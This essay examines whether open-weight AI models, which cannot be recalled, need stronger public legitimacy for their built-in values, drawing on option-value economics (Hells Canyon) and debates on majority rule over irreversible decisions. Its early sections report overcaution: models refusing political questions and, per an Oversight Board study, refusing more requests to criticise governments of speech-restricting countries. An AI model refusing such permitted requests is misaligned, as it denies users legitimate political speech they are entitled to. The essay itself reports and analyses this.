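# Whether AI models that cannot be recalled need stronger public legitimacy for the values built into them

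## The argument and what it assumes

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download, run and alter, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. The developer cannot take back the copies or the built-in values in them, meaning the dispositions on contested matters that training puts into the weights, such as which political questions to refuse. A moderation rule, which sets out in writing which posts a platform leaves up, is far easier to change. Meta can rewrite one for Facebook in a day, and the new version then applies to everyone. In April 2025 Meta announced that leading models had historically leaned left, and that its new Llama 4 would refuse fewer questions on debated political and social topics. Axios' *Meta's move on AI bias raises risk, eyebrows* (2025) reports the company's figures for such refusals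 as below 2%, down from 7% in Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 was an open-weight model too, so every copy on somebody else's computer kept its old dispositions unless the owner chose to retrain or replace it.

Some people conclude that before releasing a model it cannot recall, a developer needs more public backing for the model's values than a platform needs for a rule it can drop next week. Whether they are right depends on how values get into the model's weights and on exactly what cannot be undone after release.

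### How values get into the weights

Developers shape a model's values at several points, and some values get in without anyone deciding on them. Training starts with an enormous body of text. Meta blamed the political lean of language models on the kinds of text available on the internet, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke*. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on example conversations that contain the sort of answer they want. Many also write down principles and use them to compose or grade the examples. Later, in preference training, people or other models rate competing answers, and developers train the model to produce answers more like the higher-rated ones.

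Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, measured the effects of the later steps of training. They fine-tuned untuned models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two public datasets, and at intervals asked them 550 questions on 11 topics, including abortion and immigration. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers as support, neutral or oppose. Neither dataset was meant to teach a view on immigration, but both changed a small Llama 3 model's answers on the subject. When it was fine-tuned on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.38 and was near its peak within the first tenth of the training. When the same model was fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while the probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15.

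Preference training with a standard dataset then did little to change these stances, because the preferred and rejected answers mostly expressed the same values. Preference training could shift the stances when the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers expressed different values.

A developer may not know what values it has built into a model. The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten commercial models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders around the world. The models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of requests about permissive ones (*Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, 2026). The Board could not tell whether the cause was the training data, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of both, so developers may not have chosen some of the values in their models.

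Part of what shapes a model's answers is also outside its weights. Providers add standing instructions and automatic filters, which they can edit much as a platform edits a moderation rule. An open-weight model can also work this way. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a model for classifying content, reads a written policy each time it runs. Its users can revise that policy without retraining the model, according to Neowin's *OpenAI unveils new open-weight models for AI safety*. The case for stronger legitimacy applies only to what is in the weights.

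### Hosted and open release

A hosted model stays on its provider's computers, and users send it text and get text back. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) lists what the provider can still do after launch: update the safety filters, cut off access, monitor use, or shut the system down. A developer can do none of this to copies of weights it has published. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, adds that deleting the files from a download site achieves little, since people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral published one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party can control it. OpenAI acknowledges in its *gpt-oss model card* that it can neither add protections to its open models nor revoke access once they are released.

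Between keeping a model's weights private and publishing them, a developer can give them only to vetted researchers or choose staged release, widening access step by step with a chance to stop at each step. Weights can also become public without the developer deciding to publish them. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved applicants in 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about a week. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) calls the leak predictable. NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown requests are more effective than they are against a small model on a laptop. Neither kind of model can be recalled, in the sense of taking back or disabling every copy, but a developer or a court may still be able to reduce how much people use it.

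### Three things "irreversible" can mean

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel write in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that open-weight models come with "no undo button". One might want to undo at least three things: the distribution of copies, the values in them, and their effects on the world.

Further training can still change the values of model copies that cannot be recalled. Taiwan LLM, which NTIA cites, is an existing open model retrained on text from Taiwan to suit the language and culture there. Its makers needed nobody's permission to change the model's outlook, and their work did not alter other people's copies of the original.

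A provider can also hold every copy of a model and still struggle to revise one of its values. Bhatia and colleagues' results suggest that training on ordinary preference data may well fail to remove a political lean from a hosted model. The provider can still withdraw that model.

A model can have lasting effects on people, institutions or other models that remain after it is recalled or revised. Bhatia and colleagues think WildChat made their models neutral because its conversations came from GPT-3.5, a hosted OpenAI model that often gave noncommittal answers. OpenAI could retrain GPT-3.5 or switch it off, but those answers are already in a public dataset and have shaped models that OpenAI does not control.

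### The argument in steps

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some choices about contested values sit in published weights, and nobody can recall the copies.
2. A choice that nobody can correct later needs more justification beforehand than one that somebody can correct.
3. Where the choice concerns contested values, that justification must include a say for the public as well as care by experts.
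4. So publishing such values in open weights requires stronger legitimacy than adopting a rule that its makers can revise.

Premise 2 does not follow directly from premise 1, because premise 1 is about recall and premise 2 is about correction. The Taiwanese example shows that people can correct copies they cannot recall, but no one can correct all of them. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) points out that a developer can issue a repaired version but cannot make users adopt it. A defender of the argument has to show that this inability to correct every copy is enough for a value to count as one that "nobody can correct", even though thousands of people can each change it in their own copy.

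That paper also comes closest, among published work, to making the whole argument, but it connects the steps differently. It argues that because open release is irreversible, it needs more thorough risk assessment, with extra testing and staged release. It also recommends involving the public in release decisions, through citizens' assemblies or democratically chosen boards, but for a different reason, which is that the major AI companies are unelected and mainly serve their own and their shareholders' interests. That reason applies equally to companies that host their models and companies that publish them.

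Other advocates of public involvement start from similar premises. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) argue that democratic processes are particularly valuable for decisions with systemic effects on society, and a widely used hosted model has such effects. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) criticizes current training methods because, with few exceptions, they allow no meaningful public participation. That criticism applies however a model reaches its users. If the public should have a say over every influential model, models that cannot be recalled need stronger legitimacy only if irreversibility adds something further. It might strengthen the public's claim to a say or raise the standard the process must meet, or it might only call for more testing.

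### Legitimacy and correctness

Legitimacy is a decision-maker's right to have a decision accepted even by people who disagree with it. A decision can be legitimate without being correct. If a town council votes fairly for the wrong bypass, the vote still settles where the road goes, and a resident with a better route has no right to build it. Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can also be just but illegitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls holds that institutions can be legitimate but unjust, though never just and illegitimate. Philip Pettit thinks both are possible, because a state can impose a perfectly just order in the wrong way. Pettit's view implies that an AI developer could choose excellent values without having the right to choose them for everyone.

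Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, makes the same distinction between legitimacy and alignment, the technical work of getting a system to pursue the right objectives. Alignment does not settle what gave anyone the right to set those objectives. Abiri, however, uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among people subject to power that it is exercised rightfully. The argument above requires that whoever sets a model's values actually has the right to do so. A developer might win widespread acceptance with a well-publicised survey that changed nothing in the model, and most people who care about public input would not count that as success.

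The first of two assumptions behind the word "legitimacy" is that it applies to a company at all. Theories of legitimacy developed around states, which can coerce people, whereas a model's publisher commands nobody and anyone may decline to download the model. Abiri answers that private firms already govern in effect when they set the terms on which people speak and find information, and that court-like procedures can improve how a firm uses this power but don't explain why the firm should have it. A reader who finds this unpersuasive will reject premise 3.

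The other assumption is that expertise alone cannot make a developer's choice of values legitimate. On Joseph Raz's view, an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A sufficiently wise developer might pass that test without consulting anyone. The usual objection is that knowing best does not give a person the right to decide for others. Premise 3 depends on that objection being right, at least for questions such as abortion or immigration, where it is unclear who the experts would be.

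### Precaution, public input, consensus

"Stronger legitimacy" can refer to different demands, such as precaution, public input or consensus. Precaution means taking care before acting, for example by running more tests, releasing the model more slowly or being willing to wait. Experts can do this in private. Public input is any organised way for people outside the developer to shape the decision, from a survey to a binding vote, and its quality varies considerably. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues think processes that people volunteer for have only a weak claim to democratic legitimacy, and they rate a randomly selected, representative group with access to experts more highly. Consensus requires a certain level of agreement, which may be unanimity or, in a weaker form, a supermajority (a voting threshold above one half, such as two thirds).

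Careful testing, public consultation and broad agreement can each occur without the others. A company can test a model for a year without consulting the public, and an assembly can hear everyone and then approve a barely tested model by 51 votes to 49. A consensus rule would prevent that approval, but it would also let a minority keep the model from people who want it, and those people would have no equivalent power to veto the refusal.

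So a good argument for one remedy may not support the others. Expert testing partly addresses the worry that a mistake will be permanent, while an opinion survey does not. But testing does not address the worry that a few employees are choosing values for millions of strangers. Some writers look for consensus on the procedure for choosing values rather than on the values themselves. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) treats such "fair process" views as useful but partial, since people can agree on how to decide while other sources of misalignment remain.

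### Objections, and where the cases bear

One objection is that every deployment has lasting effects, so hosted models and moderation rules may be no more reversible in the ways that matter. Another is that open weights let users change a model's values, which may leave people freer than a hosted model that only its provider can alter. However, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) observes that open models still contain their makers' decisions, which influence whatever others build on them. The last objection is that someone else will release a model anyway. Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to open.

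Cases from inside and outside AI test these claims. The dispute over a dam in Hells Canyon, on the Snake River in the north-western United States, bears on premise 2 because it shows how economists came to put a price on option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Nuclear power and nuclear waste bear on premise 3, and on consensus in particular, because they raise the question of whether a majority may decide what later people cannot undo. Gene drives, which are genetic changes engineered to spread through a wild population, also test premise 3 because it is hard to say whose consent counts when a release will spread beyond where it started.

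Among the AI cases, two test premise 1: WizardLM-2, whose recall failed, and DeepSeek R1, which outsiders revised. GPT-4o, a hosted model, and Meta's moderation rules test the contrast in the conclusion, because they show what remained after their owners changed course. OpenAI acted on premise 2 when it delayed its gpt-oss models as a precaution. The Swiss model Apertus tests whether the kind of public input premise 3 requires is practical before an open release. Kimi K3, from China, bears on the objection that someone else will release a model anyway, and on how much any one developer's restraint would achieve if that objection is true.

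## The Hells Canyon dam: what it is worth to keep a choice open

Hells Canyon, on the Snake River between Oregon and Idaho, is the deepest gorge in North America. In 1957 four private power companies, acting together as Pacific Northwest Power, proposed to dam it at High Mountain Sheep. A public power group from Washington State then proposed a rival dam nearby, and in 1962 the US Department of the Interior urged the federal government to build its own dam at High Mountain Sheep. *The Environmental Turn in Natural Resource Economics* (Banzhaf 2016) describes this as a competition among three parties to develop the same stretch of river. The Federal Power Commission, which licensed such dams, chose the private companies in 1964.

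The Interior Department sued, and the case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967). The Court sent the case back to the Commission and told it to consider whether anyone should build the dam at all, not just who should build it.

Salmon were a large part of the reason. Adult fish swimming upstream can climb ladders, but young fish heading to the sea have to cross a reservoir with hardly any current and then pass through the turbines. In August the deep water behind the dam would hold less than three parts per million of oxygen, and salmon need about five. The Commission had admitted that efforts to save the fish would be only partly successful. Government biologists were still studying how to get fish past high dams, and the Interior Secretary had asked to postpone the dam while they worked. The Secretary also argued that the region would not need the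 electricity until at least 1972, because other plants were on the way.

So waiting seemed to have few drawbacks, and the Commission might learn something useful in the meantime, while a mistake could destroy the salmon runs for good. The U.S. Supreme Court complained that the Commission had assumed somebody must build the dam, and build it now. The Commission had never found that building at once would serve the public better than building later or leaving the river alone.

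### What the economists counted

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified when the case went back to the Commission. He had studied earlier plans for the canyon in a 1958 book with Otto Eckstein, and had treated the beauty of wilderness as outside economics. But by 1967 he argued that if people feel poorer when a canyon disappears under a reservoir, their loss is one of the costs of the dam.

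*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) estimates the value of both building the dam and preserving the canyon. A dam's yearly net benefit is the money it saves compared with the cheapest other way of generating the same electricity. The usual method assumed that this saving would stay the same as at the date of construction, which for High Mountain Sheep gave $2.9 million a year. But other power stations would get cheaper to run as technology improved, so the saving would shrink. Allowing for this reduced the dam's gross benefits by only 5 to 11%, but it cut the net benefit by about half because the dam had never been much cheaper than the alternative.

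An undammed canyon, on the other hand, would become more valuable. Demand for wilderness recreation was growing quickly, visitors were getting richer, and nobody could make another Hells Canyon. In their main calculation, the economists assumed that use of the canyon would at first grow by 10% a year, that it would reach capacity after 20 years, and that the price people would pay for a given amount of use would rise by 5% a year. They discounted future benefits at 9% a year. On these assumptions, the undammed canyon would have to be worth $80,122 in its first year for preservation to match the dam over the long run.

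They estimated that the canyon was actually worth $895,000 in that year. Nearly half came from 84,000 days of fishing, valued at $5 a day, and the rest from hunting. Compared with the traditional $2.9 million, that estimate strongly favors building the dam. But when the values of both the dam and the canyon are allowed to change over time, the canyon is worth about eleven times what it needs to be to justify preserving it.

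The recreation figures were rough, because the economists had no systematic study of demand and had to assume prices for a day's fishing or hunting. But when they varied the discount rate and the growth rates, the required first-year benefit never rose above about $147,000. The recreation estimate would have to be about six times too high to reverse the conclusion.

Under the analysis's irreversibility constraint, preserved land can be developed but never restored. A planner should therefore sometimes refuse a project that is worthwhile today, because people would soon want to undo it and could not. Fisher and colleagues did not need reversal to be strictly impossible for this result. Some developed land returns to the wild by itself, but perhaps much more slowly than people would like. Owners of old copies of published weights do retrain or replace them, so the test there is similarly how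 long badly chosen values stay in use before that happens.

These sums still include no option value. They treat the trends in energy costs and tourism as known in advance, so nobody in the model learns anything. The economists suspected that uncertainty would strengthen the case for preservation, but they left the question for later work.

### Waiting in order to learn

Two years later, Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, supplied the missing part. They considered a redwood forest that its managers could either keep for recreation or open to loggers. Their argument needs only two periods, now and later, and four assumptions:

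1. In each period the managers choose whether to preserve the forest or develop it.
2. They do not yet know how much it will be worth to have preserved it.
3. Information about this arrives between the two periods.
4. If they develop the forest now, it stays developed. If they preserve it now, they can still choose either course later.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the example of a forest that could be cleared for farmland. The income from crops is fairly predictable, but the forest may or may not turn out to contain valuable genetic material. To value waiting, one starts with the later period and works backwards. The managers keep the forest if it has proved valuable and otherwise clear it, having lost one period of farm income. One then averages the two outcomes, weighted by probability, and compares the result with the value of clearing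 the forest today. If the managers clear it today, the outcome is the same whatever they learn later, because they can no longer act on it.

Waiting can pay for reasons that have nothing to do with learning, so Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the two. Quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. Write *u*(*x*, *θ*) for the payoff in the later period, where *x* is the choice made then and *θ* is the fact that nobody knows yet. Quasi-option value is then

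E[max *u*(*x*, *θ*)] − max E[*u*(*x*, *θ*)]

where E means the probability-weighted average and max means picking the best *x*. With learning, the managers pick the best action for each possible fact, and one averages the results. Without learning, they have to pick a single action and stick to it whatever the facts are. Choosing case by case can never do worse on average, so quasi-option value is never below zero. Nor does it depend on a dislike of risk. Managers who would happily gamble still do better if they can see the cards first.

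### A release decision in numbers

To apply this to an open-weight model, suppose a developer has one ready to publish. The developer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that the built-in values will prove sound, making publication worth 100 in arbitrary units, and a 0.2 probability that they will prove badly chosen, making it worth −300. The expected value of publishing now is therefore 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20. Never publishing is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours publishing.

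Suppose the developer can also wait a year. Waiting reduces the benefit of a sound model by 10, but by the end of the year the developer knows which case holds and can withhold the model if its values are bad.

| Choice | If values are sound (0.8) | If values are badly chosen (0.2) | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −300 | 20 |
| Wait a year, learn nothing, release | 90 | −300 | 12 |
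| Wait a year, learn which case holds, then decide | 90 | 0 | 72 |

Quasi-option value is 72 − 12 = 60, which equals the expected loss the developer avoids by finding out in time (0.2 × 300). Some writers define the term differently. The OECD compares waiting with the best choice available today, which here gives 72 − 20 = 52. The difference of 8 between the two results is the expected cost of the delay.

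With full learning, waiting is better than immediate release as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than 75. Even poor tests can justify waiting. If a year of testing caught badly chosen values only half the time and never raised a false alarm, waiting would be worth 42. Waiting would still be better than immediate release if the tests caught bad values about one time in seven.

Now suppose the model is hosted. The provider launches it today. If the values are bad, the provider notices after a tenth of the harm has happened and withdraws the model. Launching at once is then worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 30 = 74, slightly more than waiting. So the same doubts about the values justify delaying the open-weight model by a year but don't justify delaying the hosted one. This is the best economic support for premise 2, that a choice nobody can correct later needs more justification beforehand.

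But the hosted model's provider doesn't need to wait only because it notices the problem early. If half the harm had happened by the time it withdrew the model, launching at once would be worth 50, and the provider should wait too. A provider that never checks its model's values gets little benefit from being able to change them.

Empirical estimates of quasi-option value are scarce and vary widely. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty did justify more conservation, but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. The chance to learn more before committing seemed to matter a great deal in a survey about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, though it had only 158 respondents. The price they put on giving up that chance was more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement. Neither result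 helps much in estimating how large the value would be for an AI release, and the 60 in the example depends entirely on the probabilities and harms used to calculate it.

### When waiting gains nothing

If the developer learns nothing during the year, waiting is worth 12 and immediate release is worth 20. A company that announces a delay "out of caution" and then runs no tests has not improved its decision. There may still be a good reason not to publish. In the example, if the probability of badly chosen values were above one in four, publishing would do more harm than good on average, and a developer that could learn nothing should keep the weights private. That conclusion comes from comparing expected harms and benefits, not from option value.

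Waiting also fails when the facts emerge only through release. A developer can test how its model answers questions about immigration, but it is harder to test what strangers will do with the weights after retraining them, or how people will react to the model in a country where the developer has no employees. If those are the facts that matter, a year of laboratory testing is again worth 12.

One way round this is to release something smaller first. Arrow and Fisher's basic argument treats development as all or nothing, but Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when partial development is possible. A small step can provide information that waiting would not. A developer might host the model for a few months before publishing the weights, or publish a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2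 in 2019. Hosting shows how people use the model but not how they would retrain it. Publishing a smaller version gives some evidence about retraining, but that version can't be recalled either.

Withholding a model can also close options for good. The Hells Canyon site would still be there after a few years of fish research, but Fisher and colleagues concluded that if the dam was worth building at all, the companies should build it immediately, because its advantage over other sources of power was shrinking every year. An AI model loses its advantage much faster than a dam. If newer models would overtake it within the year, delay might reduce the benefit by 80 instead of 10. Waiting and learning would then be worth only 16, so the developer should release it now.

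Some of the losses from a delay are permanent. A student who could have used a free model this year, and could not afford a paid one, will have studied that year without either. Software companies that need a model today will build on somebody else's, whose built-in values may be worse, and may find it expensive to switch later.

### Lost flexibility and irreplaceable loss

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein takes this objection further in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). He points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs in only one direction. A couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. "Irreversible" has to mean something narrower if it is to help us tell which choices need special care.

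Sunstein thinks that environmentalists use the word "irreversible" in two ways. Sometimes they mean that people have lost the flexibility to act on what they may learn later, which is the idea behind Arrow and Fisher's model. At other times they mean that something irreplaceable has been lost. When a species of tiger dies out, no payment or other animal can make up for the loss. Tigers are not infinitely valuable, and people will give up only so much to protect them, but someone who thinks of them as interchangeable with money has misunderstood what they are.

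From these ideas Sunstein builds an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. When a harm would be impossible or very costly to reverse, special precautions may be justified, and it often makes sense to pay something to keep one's options open, though how much depends on the details. The harm must also be serious. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible, but it doesn't call for special precautions. When something irreplaceable could be lost, Sunstein asks decision-makers to keep in mind what kind of thing it is, but he offers no formula for how much caution is enough.

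Badly chosen values in published weights fit the idea of lost flexibility better, because the developer can no longer correct every copy, which it might want to do after learning more. It is less clear that publishing a model destroys anything irreplaceable, since every other model and point of view remains. Arguably, if most speakers of a small language came to rely on one foreign model, local ways of discussing contested subjects might fade and never recover. That would be a serious loss, but it would come from relying on the model, and people can rely just as heavily on a hosted one.

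The main difficulty for the principle is that precautions bring irreversible losses of their own. Climate policy is Sunstein's chief example. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for a long time, so the judge Richard Posner argued that cutting emissions now buys an option to stop warming more cheaply later. Other writers started from the same uncertainty and concluded that governments should spend less now, because they cannot recover money sunk into new equipment. Cutting fossil fuel use may also mean building more nuclear power stations, which carry lasting risks. Sunstein himself thinks the losses from climate change are large enough to justify the spending. He reaches that view by comparing the likely losses on each side, because irreversibility alone cannot decide between them.

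The same is true of AI releases, so we cannot assume that the irreversible option is always worse. But releasing is still harder to undo than waiting, because a developer that waits a year can still publish, while a published model cannot be recalled. In the example, the loss from delay had to rise from 10 to 75 before it outweighed that difference. Anyone who argues that withholding is just as irreversible needs to show that the loss from delay would be about that large, which may well be possible for a model that will be obsolete in a year.

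Sunstein also notes that flexibility is not always good. People adopt constitutions partly to make certain rules harder for themselves and their successors to change. Similar reasoning can favour publishing a model's weights. A provider can change a hosted model's values overnight, perhaps under government pressure, and users may never find out. It cannot do that to a copy on someone's own computer. People who trust themselves more than they trust the provider may see the provider's loss of control as the main attraction of an open-weight model.

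### What option value leaves undecided

An expected value adds up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. Sunstein warns that the burden of keeping an option open may fall mostly on the people least able to bear it. Genetically modified crops, for instance, may carry irreversible risks, but poor countries are likely to gain the most from them. In the release example, the loss of 10 from a year's delay might fall mainly on people who cannot pay for a subscription, and the loss of 300 might fall on a minority whose beliefs the model misrepresents. The answer is 72 whoever bears these losses.

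The example also assumes that after a year everyone will agree on whether the values were sound. This is reasonable for some values. A developer could run tests like the Oversight Board's before release and find dispositions it had built in unknowingly. But no test will show what a model ought to say about abortion. Two people can look at the same results, and one will enter 100 in the table where the other enters −300. Another year of gathering information will not settle their disagreement, so they need an acceptable way of deciding whose judgement goes into the model.

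American environmental law gives the public a limited role in irreversible decisions. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, federal agencies must describe any "irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" before they start a project. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, the judge Stephen Breyer explained why the timing matters. Officials seldom tear down what they have already built, so harm is done when they make up their minds before seeing an analysis on which the public has commented. The Act lets the public comment while it can still influence the decision, but an agency that has produced a proper analysis may go ahead even if the public objects.

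Elected politicians made the final decision about Hells Canyon. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-199* (1975) created a national recreation area there and barred the Federal Power Commission from licensing any new dam inside it. It also cancelled the Asotin Dam, which Congress had authorised further down the river in 1962. The Act's stated purpose is to preserve the canyon's natural beauty and its historical and archaeological value "for this and future generations". Krutilla and his colleagues had shown that leaving the canyon alone was probably worth more than damming it, but this gave them no right to decide for Oregon and Idaho.

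Congress banned the dam by ordinary majority, and a later majority could repeal the Act and allow one. If the 1975 majority had approved the dam, no later majority could have restored the canyon as it was. Option value is a reason to wait and learn before making an irreversible choice like that. It doesn't determine who should make the choice after the wait, or whether a bare majority is enough.

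## Nuclear power and nuclear waste: whether a majority may decide what cannot be undone

In the early 1980s West Germany was divided over nuclear power and nuclear missiles. Successive governments wanted to build more nuclear power stations, and in November 1983 the Bundestag, the federal parliament, agreed to let the United States station new medium-range nuclear missiles in the country. Hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against the missiles, and protesters clashed with police around the site of a new reactor at Brokdorf, near Hamburg. The state had also tried discussing nuclear energy with citizens. *Bürgerdialog Kernenergie (1974-1983)*, by Meyer, Oertel and colleagues, examines that dialogue and what it means for today's search for a nuclear waste site.

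Many opponents doubted that a majority had the right to decide such things at all. Guggenberger and Offe (1984), in *An den Grenzen der Mehrheitsdemokratie* (At the Limits of Majority Democracy), brought together essays on majority rule. The argument associated with Claus Offe, a sociologist, is about people who lose a vote:

1. They have a reason to accept the result, because they may win a later vote and change it.
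2. This reason holds only if a later vote could change the thing they object to.
3. Some decisions have consequences that no later vote can change.
4. So when a majority takes such a decision, the losers no longer have this reason to accept it.

If a decision can't be undone, the losing side can't accept it in the hope of reversing it after the next election. They may still have other reasons to accept it, for example that everybody's vote counted equally.

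### Changing a rule and changing its consequences

Vobruba (2006), in *The Limits of Legitimation*, draws on Offe to ask when outvoted minorities in the European Union will accept a decision. Vobruba hypothesizes that they are more likely to accept it the more clearly they can expect to reverse it. Two other hypotheses concern how strongly the minority feels and whether it is concentrated in one region. Vobruba uses nuclear power stations as an example of strong feeling, not of irreversibility. People near Brokdorf cared intensely about the reactor and lived close together, so we cannot tell from their refusal to accept it how much irreversibility mattered.

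Vobruba's account is also about when people do accept decisions, whereas legitimacy here concerns when they ought to. Andrae (2017) addresses legitimacy directly in *Rationalität, Demokratie und Reversibilität*, arguing that majority rule is justified over time only if a minority that becomes the majority can revise the old majority's decisions. Andrae then distinguishes between revising a rule and reversing its consequences. A parliament may be free to repeal a law but unable to undo its effects.

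Opponents of nuclear power in Germany eventually won, and the country's last three reactors shut down in April 2023. But Germany still has to find somewhere to put roughly 27,000 cubic metres of high-level radioactive waste. Offe, whom Andrae quotes, wrote that such waste will shape the living conditions of future generations for thousands of years, like a fact of nature. Those generations had no vote in the 1980s, so they are worse off than the outvoted minority, who at least took part.

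Offe put decisions about weapons in the same class, but stationing the missiles turned out to be easier to undo. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to scrap them, and by 1991 they were gone. The protesters had feared a nuclear war, which nobody could have undone. The missiles may have made such a war more likely, but until it happened a later government could still remove them.

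Andrae also has a category for decisions that people could reverse in principle but only at a prohibitive cost. A cost is prohibitive if a whole society would prefer a different option but is unwilling to pay for the change. Demolishing the Palace of the Republic in Berlin cost more than €100 million, but Germany paid, so the decision to build it was reversible in Andrae's sense. The values built into published weights probably belong in the prohibitive category, because nobody can find everyone who has a copy, let alone make them retrain or replace it.

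### Somebody has to decide

Zippelius, Lohmar and Strübel (1987) took up the dispute in an issue of the journal *Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte*. Reinhold Zippelius, a constitutional lawyer, replied to writers who held that citizens had agreed to majority rule only for ordinary matters. They argued that a minority that believed its survival or safety was at stake had never agreed to be outvoted.

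Zippelius disagreed. He thought a country most needs a binding procedure for questions that people consider vital, because few people would start a civil war over a minor dispute. If the majority may not decide those vital questions, a minority will, presumably one that claims to understand them better. Other minorities can make the same claim, and then the country has no peaceful way to choose between them.

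This is a good reply to anyone who wants the losing side to have the final say, because blocking a power station is also a decision, and those who wanted cheap electricity have to live with it. But Zippelius defends majority rule partly as a process of trial and error, in which today's minority can criticise a decision and may later get it changed. That part of his defence does not apply to an error that no one can correct. So Offe's argument still holds in a limited form. A majority may still be the best body to decide, but the people it outvotes have less reason than usual to accept the result.

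Zippelius adds that everyone must be free to leave a state whose basic order they reject. Emigration may help someone who cannot live with a country's laws, but people born in 2300 will have had no chance to leave before the country produced nuclear waste in 1983.

One could make up for the weaker reason to accept a majority's decision by requiring more votes in favour or by making the decision easier to reverse. Vobruba recommends both for the European Union, with supermajorities on basic questions and a clause that lets a country leave.

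### A model of voting when people can wait

In *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, Messner and Polborn (2012) work out what the voting threshold should be when a group can postpone an irreversible choice. Their model has two periods and an odd number of voters. If the project goes ahead, each voter in each period receives either 1 or 0, by chance, and pays a cost *c*. At the first vote, voters know only what they would receive in the first period. If the project passes, it stays in place for both periods. If it fails, they learn what they would receive in the second period and vote again under the same threshold.

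Suppose there are three voters, an even chance of receiving the benefit, and a cost of 0.15 per period. A voter who would receive nothing in the first period can expect 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 from adopting the project at once. Whether this is better than waiting depends on the rule:

| Rule | Worth of waiting to that voter | Chance of adoption at the first vote | Expected worth per voter |
|---|---|---|---|
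| Two of three must agree, second vote possible | 0.30 | 50% | 0.625 |
| All three must agree, second vote possible | 0.11 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Two of three must agree, no second vote | 0 | 100% | 0.70 |

Under simple majority, this voter prefers to wait, because the project has a reasonable chance of passing later if it suits them. Under unanimity, this voter supports the project now, because it would probably fail at the second vote, when all three voters would have to benefit at the same time. The stricter rule therefore leads to earlier adoption.

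The last row shows the model's other surprising result: in this case, the group does better if nobody can wait. Voters who hold out for more information do so for their own benefit and ignore what others lose in the meantime. The option to wait can therefore hurt a group of voters, though it never hurts a single decision-maker, as with quasi-option value in the Hells Canyon case.

When a project is bad, meaning that losers lose more than winners gain, people who benefit today may still vote for it. They expect to lose overall, but they fear that others will impose it later, when it no longer benefits them. A higher threshold makes that less likely, so they are more willing to wait. It also helps at the second vote, when the remaining projects are worse on average because the best have already passed.

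Messner and Polborn find that when voters have an even chance of benefiting and all levels of cost are equally likely, the best threshold is between about 63.6% and two thirds. In the same setting without a second vote, a simple majority is best. The case for a modest supermajority therefore doesn't depend on assuming that minorities have special rights.

The result doesn't transfer easily to AI models. It depends on voters learning what they want over time, and Messner and Polborn say it fits badly where people already know, as with ethnic or gender quotas for jobs. Questions such as abortion are similar. Someone who objects to an AI model's answers on abortion will very likely still object next year, so a second vote would find much the same people on each side. The voting model is more useful for things people can't yet judge, such as whether an AI tutor with a particular outlook will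 be good for their children.

The same mathematics gives another reason for a higher threshold, unrelated to waiting. If each winner gains 0.3 and each loser loses 0.7, a project does more good than harm only when more than 70% of voters win. A model whose values slightly please most people and badly misrepresent a minority might need that sort of support, whether it is released or hosted.

### Whom a supermajority favours

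The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Counting the Many* (2013) that supermajority rules are hard to square with treating voters as equals, because they give votes for the status quo more weight than votes against it. If a change needs two thirds and 60% want it, the 40% who don't will win. The rules also protect a minority that is already satisfied, which may be the rich or the well connected, but not one that needs a change. Schwartzberg would rather slow majorities down, with delays and further deliberation, than let a minority block them.

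The economist Guttman, whom Messner and Polborn cite, shows that requiring unanimity blocks many projects that are worthwhile overall but leave somebody worse off. When the two sides' gains and losses are symmetrical, simple majority makes the fewest mistakes overall, counting both worthwhile projects rejected and unworthwhile ones approved.

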